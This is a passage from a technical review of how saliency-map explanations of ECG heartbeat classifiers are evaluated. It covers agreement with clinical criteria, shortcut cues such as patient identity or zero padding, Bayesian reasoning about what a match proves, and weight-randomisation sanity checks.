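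SIGN also has a weakness in flat segments near the baseline, where a little noise or a slightly different filter can turn +1 into −1, which reverses the sign of the relevance. Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they developed SIGN in earlier work. They ran every method through the same pipeline and published the code, so other groups can test whether SIGN's advantage holds under a different scoring rule.

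Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, had earlier preferred the plain gradient, using its size and ignoring its direction. They trained two types of convolutional network to predict the height of the P wave, R wave or T wave in each lead. A map for P-wave height should highlight the P wave. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM placed the most relevance around the R peak, even for networks that predicted the height of another wave.

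These networks may have used the R peak as a timing reference within the beat, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, so some relevance there could be correct. They report that the plain gradient was the only method with its highest relevance around the correct wave in all six experiments. However, they seem to contradict this in a caption, where they write that all four methods gave more relevance to the QRS complex than to the target. Either way, the bias towards the R peak appears in a second study with different networks and a different task.

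### QRS-based diagnoses are an easy test

All 13 methods beat chance on LBBB and 12 on RBBB, but only five on ischemia. The networks were accurate on all three conditions, but the reference regions differ. A bias towards tall waves raises the score for a bundle branch block, where the region contains the tallest wave, and lowers it for ischemia, where the region is the ST segment.

For these two diagnoses, coverage also gives high scores to maps that don't reflect the criteria, which concern the width and shape of the QRS complex. Gumpfer and colleagues observed that methods driven by signal height tended to concentrate relevance on a single point, usually the R peak, while the SIGN methods spread it along the complex. Both patterns lie inside the region, so coverage does not distinguish them. LRP-ε's 95.6% on RBBB is the best score in the study, but relevance concentrated on the R peak shows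 very little about whether the complex is wide or has a second R wave.

Wagner and colleagues' evidence of agreement has a similar limitation. They aligned maps on the R peak, averaged them over the 100 recordings with the highest predicted scores for each condition, and compared the averages with clinical rules. They found good agreement for an enlarged left ventricle, LBBB and two kinds of old heart attack. The main criteria for all four conditions (tall R waves, a wide complex and abnormal Q waves) lie in the QRS complex.

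Their comparison was also stricter because it considered the leads. For old heart attacks at the front of the heart, the relevance lay almost entirely in V1 and V2, which fits the diagnostic rules and would be hard to explain by signal height alone. The match was looser for LBBB. Relevance was concentrated in V1 for both networks, as expected, but the maps also highlighted the second half of the P wave and the segment after it. The researchers suggest that the networks may respond to a smoother start of the QRS complex.

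In van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's LSTM study, three of the four classes (normal beats, RBBB and PVCs) also have their main visible signs in the QRS complex. A match on those classes is therefore weak evidence, even before considering how the researchers judged it. Early beats from the atria would be a harder test because one of their important signs is the P wave, which is a low signal.

### One network, very different agreement

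The choice of method could reverse a researcher's conclusion about the ischemia network. LRP-ε's 4.6% coverage would suggest that the network doesn't use the ST segment, while the SIGN version's 63.8% would suggest that its classifications are based on the guideline criteria. Researchers who can choose the method after seeing the maps can therefore largely determine the level of agreement.

Gumpfer and colleagues set out to measure plausibility, not faithfulness, so they ran no deletion tests and did not check whether the maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. They avoided deletion because it produces unnatural ECGs, so a fall in the score may come from the strange signal rather than the missing evidence. They accept that low coverage is ambiguous, because either the network ignores the region or the saliency method fails to show that the network uses it.

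The ranking of methods is still informative, since methods that disagree about one network cannot all describe it equally well, but it doesn't identify the better description. If the ischemia network relied mainly on the R peak and T wave, the map with 4.6% could be the more faithful one. Using only correctly detected cases also makes it harder to notice a network that is right for the wrong reasons.

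Convolutional networks on another dataset show the same dependence on method. In *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, Neves, Folgado and colleagues compared the most relevant stretch of each MIT-BIH beat with shapelets, short pieces of signal that best distinguish the classes. Their overlap score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and random relevance scored 0.11. For one four-class convolutional network, the explanation methods LIME and SHAP scored 0.88 and 0.05. The shapelets came from a separate classifier that made errors of its own, and Neves and colleagues caution against treating them as the truth.

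### Finding the abnormal beat in a longer recording

Another way to get a reference is to mix normal and abnormal beats in one recording and test whether the map finds the abnormal ones. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, did this with an 18-layer convolutional network and eight-second recordings from a single lead. Each abnormal recording contained at least one PVC or early atrial beat. They used three measures:

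- The localization score compares the abnormal beats, which cover n points, with the n points of highest relevance. It divides the number of points in both sets by the number in either. If each set has 200 points and they share 100, the score is 100/300, or 0.33.
- The pointing game checks only whether the single most relevant point lies in an abnormal beat.
- The degradation score compares how fast the prediction deteriorates when the researchers flatten the most relevant stretches first and when they flatten the least relevant ones first.

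| Map | Localization score | Pointing game | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |
| Gradient | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Gradient × input | 0.218 | 0.574 | 0.875 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM came first on every measure, and Suh and colleagues recommend it for ECGs. Its lead is large only on the localization score, where roughly 65% of its selected points lay in abnormal beats, against about 20% for a random map. Broad, continuous maps like Grad-CAM's do better on this score than the scattered peaks that gradient methods tend to produce, because the selected points have to fill a whole beat. In the pointing game, which needs only one point, integrated gradients did almost as well as Grad-CAM.

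This also helps explain why Wagner and colleagues found Grad-CAM unsuitable. They wanted to locate one wave within a beat, and a blurred map can highlight the right beat but miss the right wave.

The localization and degradation scores also disagree. Gradient × input scored less than half as well as Grad-CAM on localization but almost as well on degradation. The points it ranked as most relevant strongly affected the prediction, even though many of them lay outside the abnormal beats. Timing could legitimately explain this, since a beat is early only in relation to its neighbours. A faithful map might highlight the R peak before an early beat, and both localization measures would count this as an error.

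Suh and colleagues included a random map but no map of signal height. PVCs are often taller than the beats around them, so signal height alone might be enough to locate many of them. Early atrial beats usually have a normal QRS complex and would be harder to locate this way. Separate scores for the two kinds of beat would show how much of the result depends on height, but the published scores combine them.

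None of these measures tests agreement with a diagnostic criterion, since any point in an abnormal beat counts as correct. Siddiqui (2022), in *Quantifying Trust in Deep Learning With Objective Explainable AI Methods*, came closer by comparing maps from a convolutional network with experts' marks on ECG images. Features that only the experts marked counted as "overlooked", and features that only the map highlighted counted as possibly "novel". Separating the two kinds of mismatch is helpful, although a "novel" feature may just be an error in the map.

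### Asking ECG readers

Researchers can also ask ECG readers to judge the maps, without using a reference region. Neves and colleagues showed 20 MIT-BIH beats to a cardiologist, a recent medical graduate and a resident in geriatrics. The readers classified each beat, saw the explanation, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they learned the correct class and rated how useful the explanation was and how typical it was of that kind of beat.

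The explanations barely affected accuracy. The cardiologist's accuracy fell from 70% to 65% and the resident's from 65% to 60%, a difference of one beat each. The graduate, who started at 80%, corrected one beat. On a scale from 0 to 5, the cardiologist rated the explanations' usefulness 1.6 on average, and the graduate rated it 3.1.

Typicalness is the rating closest to a check of expert agreement. It averaged 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5 and was highest for ventricular beats, with a median of 4. These are mostly PVCs, whose QRS complex is large and visibly abnormal, so the best-rated class was again one where a map that follows signal height could look right. For fusion beats, the graduate noted that the explanations highlighted other parts of the beat instead of the intervals that clinicians measure.

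A larger study tested a diagnosis for which the ST segment matters. Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, used a convolutional network that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, first without and then with saliency maps. They answered on a scale from −3 to +3:

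| Question | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of the map | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness of the map | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Confidence in the network's prediction | 1.71 | 0.56 |

The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. The coverage score would not detect this, because it counts relevance in the wrong lead as fully correct. Riek and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network's convolutional layers combine information across leads.

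Ratings can pick up such details without anyone defining them in advance, but they have no built-in chance level. A relevance of 0.96 would be easier to interpret if the same clinicians had also rated random maps and maps of signal height, without knowing which was which. If the height maps also scored around 1, the rating would reflect where clinicians expect to see colour on an ECG, regardless of what the network had learned.

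## How a model can match expert features without relying on them

A map that follows signal height can highlight the region clinicians expect, regardless of what the network has learned. Even an accurate map can mislead, because it can highlight that region when the network doesn't use the clinical sign itself. The network may instead use another cue in the same part of the beat, or one that usually accompanies the sign in the data.

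### Two models with the same map

Suppose a training set contains 500 RBBB beats and 500 normal beats. Every RBBB beat has a QRS complex 140 ms wide with a small notch after the R peak, while every normal beat has a complex 95 ms wide with no notch. A "width model" classifies a beat as RBBB if the complex lasts at least 120 ms, and a "notch model" does so if it detects the notch.

Both models classify all 1,000 beats correctly, and a larger test set of the same kind would not separate them. For any RBBB beat, an accurate map of either model puts all its relevance inside the QRS complex, so both get a coverage of 100%. They disagree only on beats that have one cue without the other:

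| Beat | Width model | Notch model |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, with notch | RBBB | RBBB |
| Narrow, without notch | Normal | Normal |
| Wide, without notch | RBBB | Normal |
| Narrow, with notch | Normal | RBBB |

Now suppose another hospital contributes 100 RBBB beats and 100 normal beats. All the RBBB beats are wide, but only 60 have a notch, as do 5 of the normal beats. The width model is still 100% accurate, while the notch model classifies 155 of the 200 beats correctly (60 RBBB and 95 normal), or 77.5%. If the researchers compute maps only for correctly detected RBBB beats, as Gumpfer and colleagues did for each of their conditions, coverage remains 100% for both models.

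A finer map would not necessarily help. Suppose the width model depends mainly on the voltage 60 ms after the R peak, where only a wide complex still has a deflection, and the notch model depends mainly on the voltage 40 ms after the peak. These points are 7 measurements apart. An occlusion map that blanks out 25 measurements at a time would spread each point into a triangle 49 measurements wide, and the two triangles would overlap by about 74%. The maps might differ more on normal beats, but the width model would look like the faulty one because its map would highlight the ST segment.

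Researchers could tell the models apart by testing them on beats edited to contain only one of the two cues. Without such beats, neither accuracy nor coverage can distinguish the models.

### Other cues inside the reference region

Cases like the notch do occur, because a reference region usually contains more than one predictive feature. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes this problem for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of linked points. In one widely used artificial dataset, the correct explanation is supposed to be a "house" made of a square and a triangle. For several types of point, the square or the triangle alone predicts the label about as well as the whole house. A network that uses only the triangle still gets the right answer, and its map still falls inside the house.

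For RBBB, a network could use the depth of the S wave, which is not one of the criteria. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's maps highlighted the S wave in both of their RBBB examples, but they would do so whether the LSTM used the wave's depth, its width or a small irregularity peculiar to one patient.

### Evidence in two places

In LBBB, the QRS complex is wide and the T wave usually points in the opposite direction. Suppose a model assigns an evidence value of 1.0 to the QRS complex and 0.95 to the T wave, and uses the larger value as its score. The gradient map gives all the relevance to the QRS complex, because a tiny change in the T wave doesn't affect the larger value, so coverage is 100%. But if researchers replace the QRS complex with a normal one, the score falls only to 0.95 and the model still classifies the beat as LBBB.

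The map is correct about small changes, but it suggests that the model needs the QRS complex when the T wave would be enough. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises a related argument by Lukas Faber and colleagues (2021). If either of two patterns is enough for a class and both are present, removing one leaves the output unchanged, so a deletion test wrongly suggests that the removed pattern is unimportant. In the LBBB example, the classification changes only when both signs are removed. Whether the model relies on the QRS complex therefore depends on what else the beat contains.

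Faber and colleagues also pointed out that a model may need no evidence for one of its classes, because it can output "class 0" by default and switch to "class 1" only when it finds a certain pattern. A heartbeat classifier could treat "normal" this way, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's LSTM did start from "normal" in the examples they plotted. Deleting parts of a normal beat would hardly change such a classifier's score. But rescaling makes even tiny changes look bright on the map, and if the brightest part happens to be the QRS complex, the map matches what cardiologists expect.

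### Recognising the patient

A network can also predict the beat type by recognising whose beat it is. This works well on MIT-BIH because a few people supply most or all of the beats of some types, as PhysioNet's *Tables of Beats and Rhythms* show:

| Beat type | Beats | Recordings that contain them | Largest share from one recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBBB | 8,075 | 4 | 31% |
| RBBB | 7,259 | 6 | 30% |
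| Paced | 7,028 | 4 | 30% |
| Atrial premature | 2,546 | 27 | 54% |
| Ventricular escape | 106 | 2 | 99% |

If researchers split the beats at random, every recording appears in both the training and the test set. A classifier that identified only the recording and answered with its most common beat type would then correctly label every LBBB beat, every paced beat and 93% of the RBBB beats. It would miss every PVC, because PVCs are not the most common beat type in any recording.

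The shape of the QRS complex varies from person to person, so a network could learn to recognise a handful of people by it. A faithful saliency map of that network would highlight the QRS complex and so agree with the criteria for bundle branch block, even though the network was identifying people rather than the condition.

A patient-wise split makes this cue useless in the test, provided that recordings 201 and 202, which come from the same man, are on the same side of the split. A network can still learn to recognise the training patients, but if it depends on doing so, it should perform badly on new ones. The split doesn't protect against a cue that the test patients share. If everyone with RBBB in the toy example had both a wide complex and a notch, the notch model would do well on a patient-wise test too.

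The small number of patients also limits what the test can show. *Detection of inter-patient left and right bundle branch block heartbeats in ECG* reports that an ensemble of classifiers found 91% of the LBBB beats and 93% of the RBBB beats in patients not used in training. However, it labelled 6,339 normal beats as LBBB, so 63% of its LBBB labels were wrong. The test set had 3,476 RBBB beats, exactly the number in recordings 212, 231 and 232 together, so they probably came from three people. A shortcut that happened to work for those three would have looked like general skill.

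### The recording lead and electrical noise

According to PhysioNet's recording notes, the upper signal in MIT-BIH recordings 102, 104 and 114 is V5 instead of the usual modified lead II. Two of these three patients had pacemakers, so 54% of the beats in these recordings are paced, compared with 3.5% in the others. A network that receives only the upper signal could therefore use the lead as a clue to pacing.

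The lead changes the shape of the whole beat, most visibly the QRS complex. A network that had learned to recognise a V5 complex could therefore have a saliency map centred on the QRS complex. Such sensitivity to the lead is plausible, because Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby suspected that a different lead had contributed to one of their LSTM's errors.

Noise can also distinguish recordings. According to PhysioNet, most of the mains interference arose when the original tapes were played back. It appears at 60 Hz in some recordings, but at 30 Hz in those digitised at twice normal speed. The 3 to 45 Hz filter in the 2017 study weakens the 60 Hz interference but lets the 30 Hz interference through, so it may have made the difference between recordings clearer.

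A network would probably detect a 30 Hz ripple most easily in the flat parts of the beat. A faithful saliency map would highlight those parts and so disagree with the criteria for RBBB. When a network relies on such noise, its map would match the criteria mainly if the explanation method multiplies relevance by signal amplitude, which shifts the relevance to the QRS complex.

### Beat length and zero padding

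The zero padding in *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, by Jones, Deligianni and Dalton, can reveal how long a beat lasts. At 75 beats a minute, a normal beat cut halfway to its neighbours has 288 measurements, so 142 of the 430 values in each lead are padding.

If an early atrial beat arrives 0.5 seconds after the previous beat and the next beat follows 0.85 seconds later, the early beat's segment lasts half the total, 0.675 seconds or 243 measurements, so it gets 187 zeros. A PVC that arrives equally early is often followed by a longer pause. If that pause lasts 1.1 seconds, the segment has 288 measurements, as many as the normal one, so length alone would distinguish the early atrial beat from the normal beat but not this PVC.

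The rule would fail for another patient. A healthy person whose heart beats 90 times a minute has normal segments of 240 measurements, almost the same length as the early atrial beat's segment above. A network that had learned "short means early" would mislabel many of this person's normal beats as early.

The padding may contain information about a beat's shape as well as its length. Jones and colleagues describe rescaling each ECG to run from 0 to 1 as their last step. If they did this after padding, the padded zeros took on a value that depends on the beat's minimum and maximum. The padding would sit at 0.2 for a beat that runs from −0.25 to 1 mV, and at 0.5 for one that runs from −1 to 1 mV. Its level would then reflect how deep the S wave is relative to the R peak, and a relatively deep S wave is a sign of some PVCs.

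### Random splits and unseen patients

Jones and colleagues trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on eight beat types and tested each in two ways. In one test, they split the beats at random, with 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. In the other, they tested on recordings 104, 113, 119, 208 and 210 and used the remaining 43 for training and validation. They balanced the classes by discarding normal beats and duplicating rarer ones. The duplication also repeated the quirks of the few patients who supplied the rare beats.

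They summarised the results with the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the beats of a given type that it finds. The macro score is the plain average over all types. For the LSTM, it fell from 0.84 on randomly split beats to 0.39 on unseen patients:

| Beat type | LSTM's F1, random split | LSTM's F1, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
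| Normal | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Paced | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PVC | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Atrial premature | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| LBBB, RBBB and two kinds of escape beat | 0.53 to 0.99 | No test beats |
| Macro F1 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The 0.39 average counts four beat types as zero because the five test patients had no usable beats of those types, though Jones and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to poor generalization. On the four types that were present, the average fell only from about 0.91 to 0.77. Atrial premature beats account for that whole fall, since the other three types averaged 0.98 in both tests.

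On the new patients, recall for atrial premature beats fell from 0.90 to 0.38, and only 10% of the LSTM's labels for this type were correct. A shortcut such as beat length could explain this, but a simpler explanation may be that the test beats were of a kind rare in the training data. PhysioNet lists no ordinary atrial premature beats in the five test recordings, only 28 "aberrated" ones, which the ventricles conduct abnormally. If the researchers grouped the two kinds together, the LSTM could have failed on these beats without using any shortcut.

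All the paced test beats came from recording 104, which has the same unusual upper lead as recording 102 in the training set. The network may have classified these beats well because it recognised the altered QRS complex of a paced beat, as Jones and colleagues suggest, but this test can't rule out that it recognised the lead instead.

### What the segment maps suggest

Jones and colleagues made their class-level maps for the convolutional network trained on randomly split beats, not for the LSTM. They divided each beat's map into 0.1-second blocks outwards from the R peak, averaged the saliency in each block, and then took the median of these averages over all beats of a class.

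The maps generally emphasised the QRS complex in the first lead. For paced beats, they highlighted the R peaks in both leads. The maps for normal and atrial premature beats were very similar. They highlighted the QRS complex in the first lead and the end of the second lead, but did not highlight the T wave in either lead. The researchers suggest that the network may have used the end of the second lead to determine the beat's length.

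The arithmetic above makes this plausible, since length can help separate these two classes. It would also explain how a network could produce a map that looks right in the first lead while using a cue that fails on patients with a different heart rate. But the evidence is indirect. The end of the second lead is also the end of the whole 860-measurement input, where convolutional layers can produce unusual values. The network that produced the maps was not the one tested on unseen patients, and nobody changed the length of the padding to see whether the output changed.

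For ventricular escape beats, the map strongly highlighted the QRS complex in the second lead but not in the first. Jones and colleagues suspected noise and pointed out that most of these beats came from the same patient. Recording 207 contains 105 of the 106. If the map had highlighted the first lead instead, it would have looked normal, and the same dependence on one patient could have gone unnoticed.

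### Eight classifiers and eleven segments

*Development of Interpretable Machine Learning Models to Detect Arrhythmia* (Verma, 2022) extended this approach to eight classifiers, including a convolutional network and an LSTM. Verma divided each MIT-BIH beat into 11 segments and assigned segments 1–4 to the PR interval, 5–7 to the QRS complex and 8–11 to the ST segment. With about 220 measurements per beat, segments 8–11 run from roughly 83 to 306 ms after the R peak, so they also include much of the T wave.

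Verma measured each segment's importance by shuffling its values between beats and recording how much the classifier's performance fell. With beats split at random, seven of the eight classifiers depended most on the QRS complex. The eighth, the LSTM, depended more on the ST segment, although its accuracy of 94.0% was nearly the same as the convolutional network's 94.1%. Two accurate networks trained on the same beats can therefore depend most on different parts of them.

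Verma also computed Grad-CAM maps for the two networks and repeated the analysis on the same five unseen patients that Jones and colleagues had used. These were the average results:

| Network and split | Grad-CAM | Shuffled segments |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, random beats | QRS complex | QRS complex |
| LSTM, random beats | ST segment | ST segment |
| Convolutional, unseen patients | QRS complex | End of QRS complex and ST segment, with a smaller peak in the PR interval |
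| LSTM, unseen patients | QRS complex | End of QRS complex and ST segment |

With the patient-wise split, a check based on Grad-CAM would have found that both networks agree with cardiologists, but shuffling suggests that both depended more on later parts of the beat. Among these studies, this result comes closest to showing an LSTM that matches the expected region without mainly relying on it.

This example is imperfect because shuffling joins pieces of different beats and can create jumps that no heart produces. Verma also calculated the neural networks' importance scores through a surrogate model, which may not behave like the original. Grad-CAM used the outputs of the LSTM's last recurrent layer, so a highlighted ST segment could reflect QRS information still held in the LSTM's memory.

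The test patients had no LBBB, RBBB or ordinary atrial premature beats, so the comparison doesn't cover the diagnoses for which QRS width matters most. Accuracy rose to 97% for the LSTM and 98.7% for the convolutional network, but class-averaged precision, recall and F1 fell to 55–70% for the better classifiers. Verma nevertheless concluded that the focus on the QRS complex "proved that the prediction process agrees with medical literature".

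The agreement with clinical criteria might also reflect how much each segment varies between beats. Verma calculated this variation and found that the Grad-CAM results were consistent with it. Over all beats, the variation was greatest in the middle of the QRS complex. For LBBB beats, it was greater in the ST segment, which the LSTM's map also highlighted. Segments that vary a lot can carry more information, so a good classifier might well use them. But researchers can calculate this variation without training a network, so they should check whether a map agrees with the criteria any better than the variation does.

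### Why the reference can't separate the models

The two toy models get the same score because the reference region doesn't depend on the model, and a saliency map that divides the beat into a few regions is the same for both.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model relativism" as a requirement for any such score, which means the preferred explanation should be able to change when the model changes. The paper shows that even references taken from a model's own weights can fail this requirement. For example, two inputs have weights of 0.99 and 0.98 in one linear model, and 0.99 and 0.01 in another. Six common measures of agreement give an explanation the same score for both models, because they depend only on the order and sign of the weights. A reference fixed for each input fails more completely, because it contains no information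 about the model.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* that several rationales can lead to the correct label, and that a trained network may have learned only one of them or an entirely different one. When they know all the valid explanations, they compare a map with each and keep the best score. For RBBB, researchers could accept either the second R wave in V1 or the long S wave in leads I and V6. This would avoid penalising a network for using only one recognised sign, but it would also make chance matches more likely, because each additional reference is another one the map could match.

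*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a poor score is due to the explanation or the model. Comparing an explanation with human reasoning assumes that the model solves the task as people do. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation gets a low score.

### How much a match should raise confidence

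A match with expert features still has some value. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) accepts that expert references are independent of the model, but argues that an explanation method's performance in sensibly chosen evaluations probably correlates with its quality. On this view, a match is evidence but not proof, and the useful question is how strong that evidence is.

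Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out:

odds after a match = odds before × (probability of a match if the model relies on the sign / probability of a match if it doesn't)

Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that their network relies on QRS width. If it does, its saliency map has a 90% chance of matching the clinical criterion. If it doesn't, the map still has a 70% chance of matching, because the QRS complex is tall and contains other useful cues. A match then raises the probability of reliance from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If a network that ignores QRS width had only a 10% chance of matching, a match would raise the probability of reliance to 90%.

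All these probabilities are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how often a match would occur without reliance. They also show what a mismatch is worth:

| Kind of check | Match if model relies on sign | Match if it doesn't | Reliance after a match | Reliance after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to pass | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| Separates the cases well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
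| Hard to pass, with an unreliable map | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 43% |

A network's failure on an easy check is more informative than its success. The bottom row may be closer to ischemia, where many explanation methods missed the ST segment even though the network was accurate. A match there is moderately informative, but a mismatch provides little evidence because the map fails so often.

Suppose the 0.7 is an average over two equally common kinds of alternative cue. Cues inside the QRS complex lead to a match 95% of the time. Cues elsewhere still lead to a match 45% of the time, because the explanation method favours tall waves. With a perfect explanation method, cues outside the complex would never produce a match, and the average would fall to 0.475. A match would then raise the probability of reliance to about 65%. Even a perfect map could not raise it much further in this example, because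 it would highlight the same region whether the model relied on a notch, a patient's characteristic shape or the recording lead.

Repeating the check on more beats doesn't solve this, because the matches are not independent. A network that uses the notch will match on every notched beat, so thousands of matching RBBB beats may provide little more evidence than one. If the matches were independent, ten of them, each with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under the other, would raise the first hypothesis from even odds to 92%.

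Matches in different parts of the beat are stronger evidence that the model relies on expert features. Suppose the maps highlight the QRS complex for RBBB and the P wave for early atrial beats. A tendency to highlight tall waves could explain the first match but not the second. If the P-wave match has a probability of 0.6 with reliance and 0.2 without it, and the two results are otherwise independent, together they raise the probability of reliance from 50% to 79%. Expert agreement is probably most convincing when the maps highlight the right feature for each diagnosis in patients the network has not seen, because this leaves fewer alternative explanations than maps that always highlight the QRS complex.

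The starting confidence matters too. If a network classifies many unseen patients correctly, confidence in it might start at 80% instead of 50%. An easy match would raise that only to 84%, so most of the confidence would come from the test on new patients, not the map.

### What a mismatch can reveal

In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) object to treating expert masks as the true explanation, partly because a mismatch may come from bad model behaviour, which is worth discovering, and partly because some decisions have several equally valid explanations.

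Researchers can often use the highlighted location to decide which possibility to examine. If a map highlights the padding, they can check whether beat length alone predicts the label, both in the training data and in other patients. If length predicts early atrial beats only in the training patients, a shortcut becomes more likely. If length predicts them in all patients after accounting for each person's usual heart rate, the network may have found a real sign of prematurity that the reference region left out. If length predicts nothing, the most likely problem is the map itself.

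A match doesn't prompt researchers to run such a check, because the highlighted region is where everyone expected it to be, but they can still run one. For RBBB, they can list the other features of the QRS complex that predict the label in their data, such as its height, the depth of the S wave or a notch that only a few patients have. They can then look for beats in which these features and QRS width predict different labels. If the data contain enough such beats from several patients, the network's errors on them will show which cue it follows. If the data contain none, researchers will have to create them.

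## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

Before creating such beats, researchers can run an easier test that changes the network instead of the ECG. They replace the trained weights with random numbers, which erases whatever the network learned about heartbeats, then recompute the saliency map and compare it with the original. If the map stays the same, it cannot show what the network learned, however well it fits the diagnostic criteria.

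### Randomising the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the cascading version, they randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. After each step they measured how similar the new map was to the original, for example by rank correlation.

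A gradient map should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Suppose a model computes the RBBB score as 3a + b, where a and b are the voltages at two points in the beat. Its gradient map is (3, 1). If random weights of −0.5 and 2 replace the trained ones, the map becomes (−0.5, 2), and the second point now affects the score more than the first. A map of signal height is (a, b) in both cases because it doesn't depend on the weights.

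The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test on networks trained to recognise photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every layer was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by GradCAM's. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model.

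They also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit, although the networks had learned nothing that connects digits with their correct labels.

### How a tall wave survives in a random network

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the sign of the relevance. When they did, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they used absolute values, much of the correlation remained, and the outline of the bird in the input image was still visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so their maps still contained the image after the random weights had scrambled the gradient.

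The same thing should happen with a heartbeat. Suppose a beat has 216 points, 36 of them in the QRS complex, and the average absolute voltage is 0.6 mV inside the complex and 0.1 mV elsewhere. Suppose a random network's gradients have random signs and about the same size at every point. The size of the gradient × input relevance is then proportional to the size of the voltage, so the QRS complex gets 36 × 0.6 = 21.6 units and the rest of the beat gets 180 × 0.1 = 18. About 55% of the relevance falls on the complex, compared with 17% for an evenly spread map. Counting only positive relevance gives the same expected share, because about half the products are positive both inside and outside the complex.

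In this example, the signed correlation between the randomised and trained networks' maps would be close to zero, so the method would pass. Yet the randomised network's map would still have a normalized coverage of about 45%, even though that network has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need both the coverage of the randomised network's map, which Fatima and colleagues did not report, and its correlation with the trained network's map.

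### Running the test on an LSTM

A one-layer LSTM can be randomised in only a few steps. With 128 units, one input channel and four classes, it has 66,560 weights in its gates and candidate values and 516 in its final classification layer. Researchers can randomise the classification weights first and then the rest. Because the LSTM applies the same gate and candidate weights at every time step, the second step affects the whole beat at once.

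After the first step, some similarity between the maps is legitimate. If nothing about the P wave remains in the LSTM's final outputs, no classification weights can make the score depend on it, and a faithful map leaves the P wave blank both before and after that step. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for image classifiers, where features that the unchanged lower layers do not pass on stay irrelevant whatever the weights in the layers above.

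The second step can instead make the test too easy. One common way of drawing starting weights leaves the forget gates of an untrained LSTM close to 0.5. By the approximation used for fading gradients, about 99.9% of the gradient then lies in the last ten steps of the window, or 28 ms. A trained LSTM whose map shows anything earlier will differ from this, so the gradient map passes mainly because training changed how long the LSTM retains information. Shuffling the trained values within each gate's weights and biases would be a fairer test, since it keeps the average bias of the forget gates. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that results can depend on how researchers draw the random weights.

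Rescaling the saliency map can also mislead in this test. Blanking out part of a beat may barely change a random LSTM's score. But if the LSTM retains information from far enough back, blanking out the tallest wave could still change the score most, because setting it to zero changes the input most. Rescaling would then make that wave bright on the map. Researchers should compare the raw changes in the score before they compare the colours.

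Researchers could instead train the LSTM on shuffled labels, which would still let it learn to retain information over many time steps. They would need equal numbers of each beat type from MIT-BIH. Otherwise, an LSTM could reach about 78% accuracy on the shuffled labels by classifying every beat as normal, without memorising anything.

A standard LSTM lacks the convolutional layer that GradCAM needs in its usual form and the type of unit where Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient, so neither method is available for this kind of network. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, ran the randomization test on time series, but only with convolutional networks, because the LSTM maps in their preliminary work were noisy or had vanished. The plain gradient and integrated gradients did well, while Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation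 often gave similar maps before and after randomization. In a separate task, they trained a bidirectional LSTM to label each moment of sensor recordings from an electric screwdriver. It was 85% accurate, slightly better than the convolutional network, but no explanation method reliably located the labelled segments.

### Twelve methods on ninety ECG networks

The largest test of this kind on ECGs also used convolutional networks. In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) collected 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. They used the median beat of each recording in eight leads to train ten networks for each of nine diagnostic classes, including RBBB, LBBB and atrial fibrillation. All 90 networks had the same 22-layer design, and the ten for each class started from different random weights, known as seeds.

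The networks performed well on 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients not used in training, with a mean area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.95 for every class. The researchers then used 12 explanation methods to produce more than 1.5 million maps and ran four experiments.

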